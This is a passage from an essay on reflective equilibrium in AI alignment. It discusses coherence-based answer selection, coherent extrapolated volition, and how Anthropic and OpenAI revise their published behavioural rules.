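A set of answers scores well when the answers make each other likely. Suppose we ask a model whether drinking should count against a kidney patient, and whether smoking should. It might give a 40% probability to "yes" on both, 40% to "no" on both, and 10% to each mixed pair. The two matching pairs then have a coherence of about −1.3 and the mixed pairs about −3.3. Maximising coherence rules out the mixed pairs but leaves a tie between two opposite views, as in the simulation with five judgements.

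Labelled examples can break the tie. In the full theory, the developer looks for the set of answers with the highest accuracy on labelled examples minus a penalty for low coherence, and the penalty shrinks as the number of labels grows. Qiu and colleagues compare this with other penalties that favour answers with a short description. They prove that theirs gives the best worst-case guarantee of accuracy if it uses the closest available approximation to the process that generates the correct answers. In practice, they take the best approximation to be a pretrained language model, which has learned from a large body of text but not yet from feedback. In preliminary experiments, coherence was a better guide to truthfulness than asking a language model directly, but they didn't test their penalty against the alternatives.

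They connect the theory to reflective equilibrium and hope to give that method a stronger justification by linking coherence to accuracy. The link is plausible for factual questions, where false answers tend to conflict with everything else a model has learned, but less so for moral ones. Accuracy in the theorem means agreement with the source of the data. If that source is what people write and approve of, the theorem can't show that those people are right, so Brandt's objection applies here too.

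In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition, the most ambitious idea of this kind. He wanted a very powerful AI system to work out what humanity would wish for if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they want to be. The system would finish the reflection that people never complete, and it would act only where the extrapolated wishes agreed. Jonker and colleagues list the proposal among those inspired by reflective equilibrium.

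Yudkowsky described several ways the extrapolation could fail to yield an answer. He used "spread" for cases where it could end in many different places, "muddle" for cases where a person's wishes contradict each other, and "distance" for cases where the result is so far from her present views that she might not recognise it as hers. The simulations suggest that spread could be common, since even very similar agents can end up in different places. A system that acts only on agreement avoids imposing one arbitrary end point but may have very little to act on. Nobody has a procedure for carrying out the extrapolation, and present raters couldn't check the result just by saying whether they approve.

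### Written rules that their authors expect to revise

Companies' published rules are the closest thing in current use to a set of revisable principles. In May 2025, Brophy described Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models as fixed. In January 2026, Anthropic published a much longer constitution, in which it says that it expects to revise the text and seeks comments on it from Claude models. The company explicitly invokes reflective equilibrium, hoping that Claude will endorse its core values after careful reflection. It says that it doesn't treat Claude's endorsement as strong evidence that the document is right, because training on the document shapes that endorsement. This caution is justified because an endorsement produced by training fails the independence constraint.

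In August 2025, OpenAI reported that it had compared its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, with the views of more than 1,000 people, who had ranked answers to value-laden prompts and explained their rankings. Where the two differed, OpenAI changed some of its rules and kept others. This resembles the search for reflective equilibrium in that OpenAI used judgements about cases to correct written principles, though the company presented it only as a way of gathering public input. To complete the exchange, OpenAI would have to go back to the people who disagreed with a rule it kept, explain its reasons and ask them to rank the answers again. If they changed their rankings, it would still need to find out whether the reasons had persuaded them or they had simply deferred to the company.
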